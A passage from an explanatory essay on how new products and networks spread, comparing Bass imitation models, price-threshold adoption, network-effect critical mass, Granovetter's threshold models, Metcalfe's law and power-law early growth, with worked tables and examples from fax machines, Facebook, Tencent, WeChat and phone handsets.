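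| Adopted after 10 years | 81% | 23% |
| Adopted after 15 years | 97% | 79% |
| Fastest acceleration | Year 3.0, at 15% | Year 9.8, at 21% |
| Peak sales | Year 6.2, at 46% | Year 12.4, at 50% |
| Yearly rate of sales at the peak | 11% | 13% |

The first product hardly has a slow period, because its sales at launch are already more than a quarter of their peak. Most people would call the second product's growth slow, then sudden, since only 2 percent of its eventual adopters have it after five years and another 77 percent adopt it over the next ten.

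Weak outside influence (a low p) lengthens the quiet period, and strong imitation (a high q) makes the rise steeper. If p fell from 0.03 to 0.001, with q still at 0.38, the fastest acceleration would move from year 3 to about year 12, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take 11.5 years instead of 9.5. If q then rose to 0.5, the fastest acceleration would come at year 9.8 and the rise would take 8.7 years.

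An error in p changes the dates less than one might expect. Halving p in the second case, from 0.001 to 0.0005, delays both dates by only about 1.4 years, because the product needs roughly one more doubling to make up for its slower start. If q is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the sales peak comes 2.5 years later. Estimating p and q from a few early years of sales is a separate, harder problem.

Real products have varied about as much as these two examples. Mahajan and colleagues calculated when adoption accelerated fastest for eleven household goods, using parameters that Bass had fitted to past sales. This point came after 2.9 years for record players, 3.1 for black-and-white televisions, 9.6 for electric bed coverings and 14.3 for refrigerators. It came at 12 percent of eventual adopters for televisions and 20 percent for refrigerators, with the other nine products in between. Because the dates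 come from past sales, they describe what happened and give little indication of whether anyone could have predicted it.

The percentages are also shares of eventual adopters, not of all households. If only 40 percent of households will ever buy a product, 15 percent of eventual adopters is 6 percent of all households. A forecaster therefore can't use a rule such as "growth takes off at 15 percent" without an estimate of how many households will eventually buy the product.

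### A smooth curve with no break

The growth rate never jumps in the Bass model. Sales grow at a rate of q − p − 2qF, which is highest at launch and falls with every new adopter. In the second case, the doubling time of sales is 1.4 years at launch and 2.4 years at the moment of fastest acceleration.

By the time sales are rising fastest, they have also reached two thirds of their peak, whatever the values of p and q, as long as that moment comes after launch. In the second case, a company that waited until then to build a factory would have only 2.6 years before the peak. The steepest rise is therefore a rather late signal, and an earlier one has to be a threshold that someone chooses. *Will It Ever Fly?*, a study of measured takeoffs, uses such a threshold, based on how much sales grow relative to their starting level.

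An abrupt break in real sales must therefore come from something the basic model leaves out, such as a price cut, a new law or a sudden improvement in the product. *A Piecewise Smooth Approach to Modeling Innovation Adoption Under Time-Varying External Influences* treats adoption as a series of smooth stretches because such shocks often explain the bumps in real data. This approach can fit a break after it has happened, but a forecaster still has to know when the next shock will come.

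### The same curve without imitation

The main objection to the Bass model is that adoption can follow an S-curve without imitation. People differ in income and taste, so they will buy at different times as the price falls.

Suppose each household has a limit, the highest price it would pay for a new appliance. The median limit is $500, about two thirds of limits fall between $300 and $820, and the logarithms of the limits follow a bell curve. The price starts at $2,000 and halves every five years. Each household buys as soon as the price falls to its limit, regardless of what its neighbours do.

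| Year | Price | Households that have bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 0.3% |
| 5 | $1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | $500 | 50% |
| 15 | $250 | 92% |
| 20 | $125 | 99.7% |

Adoption is slow, then fast, then slow again, even though the price falls at a constant rate. Adoption rises fastest in the middle because many households have price limits near $500 and few have limits near $2,000.

Both explanations put the fastest acceleration at a similar level of adoption, so even its location does not distinguish between them. In a bell curve, it comes one standard deviation before the middle, when 16 percent have adopted. For Bass's eleven products, it comes at between 12 and 20 percent. The sociologist Everett Rogers used the same 16 percent point to divide early adopters from the majority. Muller and Yogev (2006) also arrived at 16 percent in a model with an early market and a main market, but their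 figure is the average point at which main-market adopters begin to outnumber early ones.

Substitution can also happen without buyers imitating each other. Peterka derived equations for market shares by assuming that each technology has to pay for its own expansion. Producers with lower costs have more money to invest, so they grow faster and take a larger share. With two technologies and simple assumptions, the equations produce the Fisher-Pry curve.

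A good fit is therefore weak evidence for imitation. The 1995 review *Diffusion of New Products* describes the Bass pattern as recurring across many products and countries. That is a reason to expect S-curves, but varied incomes and falling prices would produce many of them even without imitation.

A survey shows how hard it is to separate the two. Mahajan and colleagues used replies from 834 subscribers to computer magazines who had adopted personal computers between 1978 and 1988. The Bass model and a bell curve each explained 99 percent of the variation in adoption. The Bass model came closer to the running total, largely because the bell curve was too low in the early years. This favours the shape of the Bass curve, but a lopsided spread of incomes could produce a similar shape.

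The subscribers' answers support both explanations. Early adopters had higher incomes and more education than late ones, as the objection would predict. But 44 percent of early adopters often recommended computers to others, compared with 10 percent of the last group, so later buyers had plenty of advice to follow. By the time of the survey in 1988, the early adopters had owned computers for years, and some probably became advisers because of that experience. The survey also did not test whether anyone bought a computer because of the advice.

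The evidence from corn favours differences in profit, at least for explaining why some areas adopted faster than others. Griliches found that yields and corn acres per farm accounted for much of the variation in speed, while measures of living standards did not explain the differences between states. He admitted that the effects of profit and living standards were difficult to separate, because poor farmers usually had poor corn land. He also thought that personality, education and social position could still affect which individual farmers adopted first.

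Iowa farmers also learned from their own fields. Almost none planted all their corn with hybrids the first time, and most began with a small part of their land. Some of the S-curve in Iowa's hybrid acreage therefore came from farmers who had already adopted hybrids and were planting more each year. A model that counts each adopter once, such as Bass's, leaves out this growth.

Most products probably spread through a mixture of imitation and differences between buyers, and the mixture matters most when conditions change. In the appliance example, 8 percent of households have bought by year 5. If the price then stays at $1,000, no more households will buy. In a pure Bass model where 8 percent of eventual adopters had bought, sales would keep growing because owners would persuade others to buy.

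## How do network effects delay growth and then speed it up?

A fax machine is useless to its only owner and becomes more useful as more people buy one. A product with a network effect like this can sell poorly for years because few people own it, then sell quickly once many people do. In the Bass model, the percentage growth rate is highest at launch and then falls, but a network effect can make it rise as more people adopt the product.

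### The start-up problem

In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, analysed how a company could launch a new communications service, using video calling as his main example. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook*, illustrates the difficulty with an example of two pairs of people, in which each person wants to talk only to their partner. If the price is low enough, the service can settle at no users, either pair, or all four people. Prices and tastes are the same in every case, so they don't determine the outcome.

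A larger example has a simple formula. Suppose incomes run evenly from 0 to 1, and the service is worth a person's income multiplied by n, the share of the population that uses it. Someone with an income of 0.6 would then pay up to 0.3 when half the population is on the network. If the richest share n has joined, the least keen user has an income of 1 − n and would pay

n(1 − n)

This amount is zero when the network is empty, because there is nobody to call. It is also zero when everyone has joined, because the last person has no income. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the population has joined.

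If a subscription costs more than 0.25, no network can last. If everybody belonged at first, three quarters of the population would be willing to pay more than 0.25, but the other quarter would leave. The service would then be worth less to those who stayed, so more of them would leave, and this would continue until nobody was left.

When the cost falls to 0.25, a network can exist for the first time, and it covers half the market. At any lower cost, the least keen user breaks even at two network sizes, and the smaller is the critical mass at that cost.

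| Cost | Critical mass | Size a network above critical mass grows to |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.25 | None | No network |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.24 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 96% |

At a cost of 0.16, a network below 20 percent shrinks to nothing and one above 20 percent grows to 80 percent. To see how quickly, suppose everyone looks at the current size, n, each round and decides whether to belong. The share who want to belong is 1 − 0.16/n.

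| Round | Start at 19% | Start at 20.1% | Start at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| 1 | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 0% | 22% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 26% | 51% |
| 4 | 0% | 38% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 58% | 77% |
| 6 | 0% | 72% | 79% |

When the network is close to the critical mass, its distance from it roughly quadruples each round, but four times a tenth of a percentage point is still very little. The network that starts at 20.1 percent therefore hardly grows for two rounds, then gains 36 points in the next three. An observer in round 1 would see a service with a fifth of the market and no growth.

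Networks can also collapse in this way. If the cost rises from 0.24 to 0.26, a network with 60 percent of the population can no longer sustain itself. It takes four rounds to fall to 50 percent and another five to reach 35 percent. After that it drops to 25 percent and then to zero.

### Which network do people expect?

In *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, Economides and Himmelberg (1994) assume that when several network sizes are possible, people coordinate on the largest. Under that assumption, as the cost falls smoothly, the network in the example jumps from nothing to half the market when the cost reaches 0.25, then grows gradually. They call this starting size of 50 percent the "critical mass", since nobody would observe a smaller network. Shy uses the term for the tipping point at a given price, which is 20 percent at a price of 0.16.

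In the example, the network can stay empty however low the cost, because anyone who expects no other users will stay away. If people fail to coordinate at 0.25, the cost could fall to 0.04 without anybody joining. A group of just over 4 percent would then be enough to start growth towards 96 percent, so a longer delay makes the eventual jump larger. Forecasters can therefore use the falling cost to estimate the earliest date a network can start, but the actual date depends on what people expect each other to do.

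In Economides and Himmelberg's model, a monopolist starts the network at the same cost and the same size as competing firms would, then restricts it to keep the price up. At a cost of 0.16, the monopolist's network would stop at 57 percent of the population instead of 80 percent. Economides and Himmelberg had thought a monopolist might do better than competing firms, because one large company can influence expectations.

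A network can be valuable even if its growth is delayed. In the example, a network of the whole population would bring its members more total benefit than it cost if the cost per person was below 0.5. At a cost between 0.25 and 0.5, the service would be worth having, but no network would survive if everyone had to pay the full cost.

Critical mass is smaller for products that are useful even without other users. Suppose the service is worth income × (0.5 + n), so that a third of its maximum value does not depend on other users. A network can then start at a quarter of the market instead of half. Once the cost falls below 0.5, the people who value the service most buy it for its stand-alone use, others follow, and the network grows to more than half the market without any coordination. If the stand-alone value is twice as high, the jump disappears. A forecaster should therefore ask early how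 useful the product would be to someone who was its only user.

Companies can also try to create a critical mass. Rohlfs considered two methods. A company could give free service to a carefully chosen group and later introduce a small charge, or it could start with a low price and raise it as the network grows. In the example, the low starting price works as long as the price stays below n(1 − n) at every stage, but the company would need to know everybody's tastes to follow that price path exactly. Rohlfs warned that the promotional costs might be ruinous.

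A network can reach critical mass with fewer users if it starts within a small group. If students care only about other students on their campus, 20 percent of a campus of 5,000 is 1,000 people, while 20 percent of a country may be tens of millions. Facebook launched one university at a time, which Schmalensee observes closely fits Rohlfs's discussion of such groups. Facebook then almost completely displaced MySpace, which had been the larger network. People could easily join a second network, so critical mass protected an established network less than it would have if users had bought expensive equipment.

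### Thresholds

People with different incomes join at different network sizes. At a cost of 0.16, the richest person in the example joins once 16 percent of the population has joined, and someone with half that income waits until 32 percent have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this percentage a person's threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) and used it to study riots, strikes and the spread of innovations.

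In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one will riot even if nobody else does, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs to see two rioters replaces the person who needs to see one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins and the riot ends there. That replacement raises the crowd's average threshold, the number of rioters a person must see before joining, by only 0.01.

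The first crowd grows by one person at a time, so thresholds do not by themselves make growth sudden. In a more realistic case, Granovetter assumed that thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people, and he varied the spread. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100. When thresholds vary more, the crowd contains more people who will act early.

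The number of rioters in each round equals the number of people whose thresholds were met by the previous round's total. With a standard deviation of 12, the riot stalls at about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, the totals, rounded to whole people, are 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94 and 100. The increases get smaller in the first few rounds, so an observer might reasonably conclude that the riot is dying out. The growth rate later rises from under 20 percent a round to more than 100 percent, although nobody's preferences have changed and nothing has happened outside the square.

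This jump in the growth rate comes from inside the network. To predict it, a forecaster would need to know the thresholds of people who have not yet acted, but can learn almost nothing about those thresholds from the number of people who have.

Chance adds to the difficulty of forecasting. Suppose that each crowd of 100 is a random sample from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. Granovetter calculated a 37 percent chance that the crowd contains nobody willing to start and a 14 percent chance that exactly one person riots. More than half of such crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Friendships also affect the outcome. When Granovetter's co-worker simulated crowds in which people gave more weight to what their friends did, the most common result for this kind of crowd was a single rioter.

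A later study gives some reason to think that real crowds are more predictable. In Granovetter's model, people always act exactly at their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people make occasional mistakes, about 3 percent of the time on average, and change their minds. They simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without mistakes, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. With mistakes, all of them did within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early and brought the count up to the next person's threshold.

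The effect was stronger in crowds of 1,000, which took about ten rounds, while crowds of ten stayed unpredictable. Mistakes could even start a cascade in a crowd with too few people willing to go first. A national market has far more than 1,000 people, so a single missing buyer is unlikely to stop a product. But these are simulations, and while they show that a cascade will probably happen eventually, they are not much help in forecasting when.

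### Does waiting slow new products?

A network effect can speed up sales because each buyer makes the product more attractive to the next. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2010) argue in *The chilling effects of network externalities* that it also slows the early stage. Customers get more from the product if others already own it, so they wait for others to buy first. If most people wait, sales stay low for longer than they would for a product that spreads by word of mouth alone.

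They studied this with an agent-based model, which simulates individual buyers, and a second model of total sales. Both models treat hearing about a product and getting more use out of it as separate effects, which the Bass model's imitation term would combine. Even without a competitor, waiting considerably reduced the present value of a new product's profits, because money that arrives later is worth less today. The loss was greater when people's thresholds were similar, which fits Granovetter's bell curves, where a narrow spread leaves few people willing to go first.

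Goldenberg and colleagues also found a "hockey stick" pattern, with a long flat start and then a steep rise, in sales of fax machines, CB radios, CD players, DVD players and cellular services. The shape alone is weak evidence that buyers were waiting for others to adopt, since steady exponential growth looks much the same on an ordinary chart. The case for a network effect depends on whether sales in the flat period were lower than price, quality and word of mouth would predict.

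Gerard Tellis (2010) raised this problem of omitted variables in *Network effects*, a published reply. He praised the adapted Bass model that Goldenberg and colleagues used but argued that network effects make markets more efficient rather than holding good products back. The size of the slowdown may also depend on who influences whom. The original simulations placed buyers on a regular grid, where each person interacts only with immediate neighbours, but Mukherjee (2014) points out in *How chilling are network externalities?* that the structure of a network can greatly change how a product spreads.

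Buyers sometimes wait to see which of two competing networks will win. Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, studied the effect of announcing DIVX, an incompatible rival to the DVD, before it was on sale. The data generally fit the view that the announcement temporarily slowed DVD adoption. This kind of waiting would not delay a product without a rival.

### Hardware or software first?

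Some network effects work through a second product. People want a CD player if there are many CDs, and record companies release more CDs if many people own players. Business journalists and academics often claimed that hardware, such as CD players, would sell only after there was a critical mass of software, such as CDs. *Indirect Network Effects in New Product Growth* (Stremersch, Tellis and colleagues, 2007) checked whether hardware sales or software came first in nine markets, using yearly data from each product's launch.

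The researchers dated the takeoff of hardware by comparing the acceleration in sales with the level of sales. They dated the takeoff of software the same way, using the amount of software instead of sales.

| Which took off first? | Markets |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Black-and-white television, CD, i-mode (a Japanese mobile internet service), the World Wide Web, Laserdisc |
| Both in the same year | Colour television, DVD, Game Boy |
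| Software | CD-ROM |

Hardware sales could take off when very little content was available. Sales of black-and-white televisions took off in the United States in 1947, when seven stations were on air. Sales of colour sets took off when American broadcasters were showing a total of 560 hours of colour a year, or about an hour and a half a day.

Stremersch and colleagues warn that a takeoff date can be wrong by several years, so a one-year gap between hardware and software takeoffs means little. They also tested whether past values of one series helped predict the other. The number of hardware owners helped predict later software in five of the nine markets. Software helped predict later hardware ownership only for CDs, where hardware ownership also helped predict software.

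Early buyers may have enjoyed owning something new, or wanted a single outstanding programme or game. Internet users could make their own content. These products had some value with almost no network, so their critical mass was probably small. The number of available titles also doesn't measure their quality, so it may understate how much software mattered.

All nine markets took off, so the results are good evidence that successful hardware did not need a large software library first. But we can't tell from them how often a lack of software prevented success.

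### The American fax boom

Economides and Himmelberg applied their model to fax machines, which are close to a pure network good. The industry had agreed on a technical standard in the late 1970s, so machines from different makers worked together and buyers did not have to guess which maker would prevail. In the early 1980s the average machine cost more than $2,000, and by 1983 Americans had fewer than a million.

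The price fell to about $500 by 1985, largely because electronic components became much cheaper, and to about $250 by 1987. The market grew by only about 20 percent a year in the first half of the decade. Demand began to accelerate in 1986, then more than doubled in both 1987 and 1988. Economides and Himmelberg put the number of machines in use at over 10 million by 1991. Elsewhere they estimate 7.6 million for 1992, which may be lower because they subtracted 13.3 percent a year for worn-out machines.

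The price of a fax machine fell by three quarters between 1982 and 1985 while growth stayed modest, and the boom came when most of the fall was over. This timing is odd if buyers looked only at the current price. Economides and Himmelberg concluded that price cuts contributed less to the surge than feedback from the growing number of machines, including machines that buyers expected others to get.

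But a falling price also gives people a reason to wait. In the model, a buyer compares the benefit from a machine with the cost of buying now instead of slightly later:

λ = ρp − p′

Here p is the price and p′ is its change per year, which is negative when the price falls. Buyers discount the future at a rate ρ, set at 20 percent. A buyer who paid $1,000 while the price was falling by $500 a year faced a yearly cost of $200 + $500 = $700. At $375, with the price falling by $125 a year, the yearly cost was $75 + $125 = $200. Once the price settled at $250, the yearly cost was $50.

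On these rounded figures, the price fell by a third between the last two steps, but the amount a buyer could save by waiting fell by three quarters. Price cuts did start to slow in 1987, when the boom began. Some of the new buyers had probably wanted a fax machine for years and were waiting for the price to stop falling, as they might have with a product that had no network effect.

The statistical model accounts for this waiting cost, incomes and the number of machines already in use. It matches the data closely but uses only 14 or 15 yearly observations, and Economides and Himmelberg call their standard errors "grossly misleading" for such a small sample. The model also has to use employees' incomes as a stand-in for the needs of the firms that bought most of the machines.

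The size of the estimated network effect is also hard to believe. In the main results, the value of a machine rises with the number of machines raised to a power between 3.6 and 6.2, so doubling the number of fax machines would make each one between 12 and 74 times as valuable to its owner. Another version of the analysis gives a power of 2.5, which would still make each machine nearly six times as valuable. For comparison, Shy reports a study of business software in which a 1 percent increase in users was associated with a 0.75 percent increase in price. At that rate, doubling the users would raise the price by about 70 percent.

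The fax estimates probably overstate the network's effect on growth. The number of machines rose every year, but so did other things that could have raised demand, such as familiarity with faxing. Adding a time trend changed the results little, but there are too few data points to separate the effects of trends that move together. Cheap machines were necessary for the boom, and the end of the rapid price cuts probably helped determine when it happened. Feedback from other users is a good explanation for why demand doubled again in 1988, but these data are not enough to determine how much of the total growth it caused.

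### Metcalfe's law

A network of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs, and one of 200 people contains 19,900, about four times as many. In the 1980s Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet system for connecting computers, proposed that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users. Writers on technology often use Metcalfe's law to explain why networks grow so fast, though the law describes a network's value and doesn't specify how fast the network grows.

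Most people call a few friends often and would never call most strangers, but Metcalfe's law treats every connection as equally valuable. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and colleagues proposed that a network's value instead grows with n log n, where n is the number of users. This follows if your most important contact is worth 1 to you, the next ½, the next ⅓ and so on. With n contacts, these fractions add up to roughly the natural logarithm of n, so the total for n users is roughly n log n. When a network grows from one million to two million users, its value then rises by a factor of about 2.1, compared with 4 under Metcalfe's law.

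In 2013, Metcalfe tested the square law on Facebook, using revenue as a measure of value and monthly active users as n, and found a good fit. Two years later, researchers added the Chinese company Tencent and reported that the square law fitted better than n log n and two other formulas. Zhang and Xu, in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe’s Law*, repeated the test with newer data. The errors below are percentages of the range between each company's lowest and highest yearly revenue.

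| Revenue rises with | Error for Facebook, 2004–2020 | Error for Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 14.8% | 16.9% |
| n log n | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| n² | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| n³ | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| n⁴ | 6.8% | 7.7% |

The n log n formula does badly in this comparison, but that is weak evidence against it, because revenue is a poor measure of what a network is worth to its users. Facebook users pay nothing, and advertising supplied 98 percent of the company's revenue in 2020. Revenue per monthly user rose from about $6 in 2013 to $31 in 2020. Better advertising tools, higher advertising prices or more adverts on each page could have caused this increase even if the network was worth no more to each user.

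The best-fitting power also depends on when the data end. For Facebook, the square law fitted best up to 2013 and the cube law from 2014. For Tencent, the cube law became the best fit in 2017 and the fourth power in 2019. That year, Tencent's users fell from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion while its revenue rose from $45 billion to $54 billion. No formula in which value rises with n alone can produce higher revenue from fewer users.

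When Zhang and Xu removed income unrelated to social networking from Tencent's figures, the change to a cube law appeared a year later in the data. They also found that both companies' costs grew roughly with the cube of user numbers. Costs and revenue probably rose together because the businesses expanded over the years, so the close fit is weaker evidence about connections between users.

### From value to growth

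Even if Metcalfe's law is right, it speeds up adoption only if more value brings in more users. Its effect then depends on whose value counts. A person who is thinking of joining does not receive the value of the whole network. Under Metcalfe's law, each user's share is proportional to n. If every outsider joins at a rate proportional to that share, and K people could eventually join, then

dn/dt = bn(K − n)

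where b is a constant. This is the logistic equation again, so a value that rises with the square of n is compatible with an ordinary S-curve.

Faster growth requires the total value of the network to drive recruitment. This could happen if each existing user recruits newcomers at a rate proportional to n, because a more useful network gives that user more reason to recommend it. It could also happen if a company's revenue grows with n² and it spends a fixed part of that revenue on advertising that always attracts the same number of users per dollar. In either case,

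dn/dt = an²

where a is a constant. Dividing by n gives a percentage growth rate of an, which rises in step with the number of users. This is super-exponential growth. To find its course, move n to one side and add up the changes from the starting size n₀:

1/n₀ − 1/n = at

n = n₀ ÷ (1 − an₀t)

A network takes 1/(an) − 1/(2an) = 1/(2an) years to grow from n to 2n users. The next doubling starts from twice as many users, so it takes half as long. For example, if a network with 1,000 users takes four years to reach 2,000, it takes two more years to reach 4,000.

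| Year | Each doubling takes half as long | Each doubling takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| 7 | 8,000 | 3,400 |
| 7.5 | 16,000 | 3,700 |
| 7.75 | 32,000 | 3,800 |
| 7.99 | 800,000 | 4,000 |

The accelerating network passes a million users about three days before the end of year 8, the point at which the formula gives an infinite number of users. The steady network takes 40 years to reach a million. Both networks have the same number of users at the start and after four years, so a forecaster who had only those two counts could not tell them apart. Careful measurements in between would show the accelerating network's growth rate doubling.

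No real network can grow to infinity, so growth must eventually slow. Multiplying the equation by (1 − n/K), the fraction of possible users who have not yet joined, gives an S-curve. Its percentage growth rate rises until half of all possible users have joined, and the number of new users per year peaks later, when two thirds have joined. A forecaster who mistook this curve for a logistic one would take that later peak as the halfway point and overestimate the final size by a third.

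As a network expands from 1,000 users to a million, its percentage growth rate rises a thousandfold if growth is proportional to n². If growth is proportional to n log n, the rate only doubles, because it rises with the logarithm of n. Over a few doublings in users, n log n growth would be hard to distinguish from a steady exponential.

User numbers for Facebook and Tencent give little support to the idea that adoption followed the value of the whole network. Zhang and Xu found that a logistic curve fit the user numbers well, although revenue rose with roughly the cube of the number of users. Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's revenue grew almost elevenfold, while its users grew only 2.3-fold, doubling about every six years. Annual totals could hide a brief acceleration soon after launch, so more detailed records, such as those for Tencent's messaging app WeChat, are a better test of early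 growth.

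## Do real networks grow exponentially at first?

The logistic curve begins almost exponentially, and so does the Bass model when most people buy by imitation. But daily and monthly records of real products often show slower than exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate falls from the first days, while almost everyone is still a possible customer.

### Power-law growth

The simplest description of this slower pattern is a power law, in which size rises as a power of the time since launch:

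I(t) = I(1) × t^η

I(t) is the number of people who have adopted by day t, I(1) is the number on the first day, and η is a fixed exponent. If η is 1, the total rises in a straight line. If η is 2, the total quadruples whenever the product's age doubles.

The percentage growth rate is η/t, so with an exponent of 2 it is 20 percent a day on day 10 and 2 percent a day on day 100. The total doubles when t rises by a factor of √2, so the doubling time is always 41 percent of the product's age. The table compares a product that grows this way with one that grows exponentially. Both have 10 users on day 1 and 1,000 on day 10.

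| Day | Exponential: users | Exponential: doubling time | Power law: users | Power law: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 days | 10 | 0.4 days |
| 2 | 17 | 1.4 days | 40 | 0.8 days |
| 5 | 77 | 1.4 days | 250 | 2.1 days |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.4 days | 1,000 | 4.1 days |
| 20 | 167,000 | 1.4 days | 4,000 | 8.3 days |
| 30 | 28 million | 1.4 days | 9,000 | 12.4 days |

A forecaster who knew only the user counts for days 1 and 10 and assumed exponential growth would overestimate the power-law product's count on day 30 by a factor of about 3,000.

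Under logistic growth, a network's relative growth rate has fallen by only 1 percent when the network reaches 1 percent of its limit, whereas under power-law growth it falls by 90 percent between day 1 and day 10, regardless of market size.

### Phones, cars, apps and scientific fields

Jin, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, tested whether early growth is exponential in four areas where people often give up something old when they take up something new. They followed handsets, cars and iPhone apps from their release, and scientific fields from their first years, counting the scientists who published in each field. For each item, they compared how well a power law, an exponential curve and a logistic curve fit its early growth.

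| | Items | Early period | Power law fits better | Power law fits very closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handsets | 885 | 180 days | 98.6% | 27% |
| Cars | 126 | 4 months | 83.5% | 29% |
| Apps | 2,672 | 7 days | 79.6% | 38% |
| Scientific fields | 6,399 | 18 years | 74.1% | 27% |

The third column of figures comes from the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The curve with the best score may still fit poorly. The last column counts only items for which a power law explained more than 99 percent of the variation. The evidence against exponential growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these products follow an exact power law.

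As a check, the researchers applied the same method to 168 curves of flu infections in American states, where they expected exponential growth. About 89 percent of the curves fitted an exponential better. The method also correctly identified 499 of 500 artificial logistic curves, so it does not seem to be biased towards power laws.

The fitting window could still affect the result. For each area, Jin and colleagues ended the early period at the time when growth most often peaked in that area. For cars, this leaves only four monthly figures, and several kinds of curve can fit four points well. But when they ended the window at each item's own peak, a power law still fit best for 73 to 90 percent of items, depending on the area.

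The samples may also favor successful products. The handsets were limited to those with at least six months on sale and at least 50 users, which left 885 of 8,928 types, and the apps were among the most popular of their month. But the researchers found the same pattern in 22,982 health and fitness apps that they had not selected for popularity, so the result for apps is less likely to come from studying only popular ones.

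A new phone also reaches shops across a country after weeks of advertising, so many people buy it on the first day without copying anyone. It starts with far more users than something that spreads from a single person. Flu has no such launch, which may be one reason for the difference.

### Why new phones lose momentum

To find out why growth slowed, Jin and colleagues used records of 3.6 million customers of a phone company in Northern Europe, from January 2006 to November 2014. They found that the chance of a person switching from handset i to handset j depended on three things:

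chance of switching = λ × N ÷ t

The chance that someone buys handset j rises with N, the number of people who already use it. It falls with t, the handset's age, because newer phones are more attractive. The propensity, λ, differs for each pair of handsets and is high, for example, for successive generations of the iPhone.

A phone's age mattered because manufacturers released new handsets at a steady rate, so a phone that had been out twice as long faced about twice as many newer rivals.

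Adding up the switches from all other handsets gives ηN/t new buyers per day, where N is the handset's popularity, t is its age, and η combines the propensities of everyone who might switch. Popularity alone would produce exponential growth, because the number of new buyers would be proportional to N. Dividing by age makes the percentage growth rate η/t, so growth follows a power law instead.

People eventually leave each handset too. Including them gives

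N(t) = h × t^η × e^(−t/τ)

where h reflects the initial excitement and τ is a measure of how long the handset lasts before it becomes obsolete. The number of users peaks at age ητ. With η at 1.5 and τ at 200 days, the peak comes on day 300.

In this model, competition slows growth even if buyers have many friends left to persuade. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from seeing who knew whom, so they could not test how much friends mattered. Communication networks may behave differently. People can install a second messaging app without deleting the first, and a large network can keep attracting users because their friends are on it, even when newer rivals appear.

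### Social networks grow in different ways

WeChat provides a test on a communication network. Zang, Cui and Faloutsos (2016), in *Beyond Sigmoids*, studied its growth to 300 million users, with 4.75 billion links between them, and found a power law instead of early exponential growth. They proposed an equation in which the force of recruitment fades with time:

dn/dt = (β/t^θ) × n(K − n)

Here n is the number of users, K is the number of possible users, β is the initial strength of recruitment and θ is how quickly that strength fades. If θ is zero, the equation is the logistic. If θ is 1, early growth follows a power law, for the same mathematical reason as in the handset model. The equation doesn't show what causes the fading, which could be waning novelty, competition or a shortage of friends left to invite.

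Other networks have grown in different ways. Lecture slides by the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec (2009) describe exponential growth for the photo site Flickr but quadratic growth (a power law with an exponent of 2) for LinkedIn. The bookmarking site Delicious grew linearly, and Yahoo Answers grew slower than linearly. *Evolution of a large online social network* (2009) found that a logistic curve fitted the growth of the Chinese network Wealink, which suggests that its early growth was close to exponential.

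*Multi-scale Dynamics in a Massive Online Social Network* (Zhao, Sala and colleagues, 2012) tracks the growth of the Chinese social network Renren using the creation time of every account, from the first in November 2005 to the 19 millionth two years later. It describes the overall growth as exponential, with dips during the Lunar New Year and summer holidays. In December 2006, a merger with a competitor increased the network from about 600,000 users to 1.3 million in one day.

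Their figures imply that the growth rate fell considerably. The network took 386 days to reach 624,000 users, an average of 20 days per doubling. After the merger, it averaged about 98 days per doubling as it grew to 19 million. The first weeks account for part of the difference, because a network with ten users can double in an afternoon. Zhao and colleagues found that daily percentage growth fluctuated wildly at first and later settled down, so Renren came closest to a steady exponential after it was large. Even then, publicity campaigns and the decision to admit people outside universities affected growth.

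Renren's user count jumped when it merged with another network, adding people who had joined that network months earlier. The growth rate of ordinary sign-ups hardly needed to change, but on a chart that didn't mark the merger, the jump would look like a sudden change in how people recruited each other.

### New words in Japanese blogs

Words can spread from person to person without a launch or a purchase. Watanabe (2025), in *Sub-exponential Growth Dynamics in Complex Systems*, followed new words and names in about a billion Japanese blog posts. The starting list contained 20,764 Wikipedia entries that had not appeared in the blogs in 2006. Watanabe measured each one's share of posts in 30-day periods and fitted the equation

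dy/dt = r × y^α

where y is the word's frequency and r sets the speed. If α is 1, growth is exponential, and if α is zero, growth is linear. Values in between give sub-exponential growth, and values above 1 give super-exponential growth. With α at 0.5, a word that is four times as common grows at half the percentage rate, and its frequency eventually rises with the square of time.

Watanabe excluded most of the original list from this test, keeping only words that grew for about two years or more, appeared in at least 30 articles at their peak, and rose fairly steadily.

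| Group | Number of words |
|---|---|
| Original list | 20,764 |
| Kept for analysis | 2,963 |
| Kept, but frequency jumped abruptly | 1,262 |
| Kept, one smooth curve | 852 |
| Kept, two curves joined together | 773 |
| Kept, three curves joined together | 76 |

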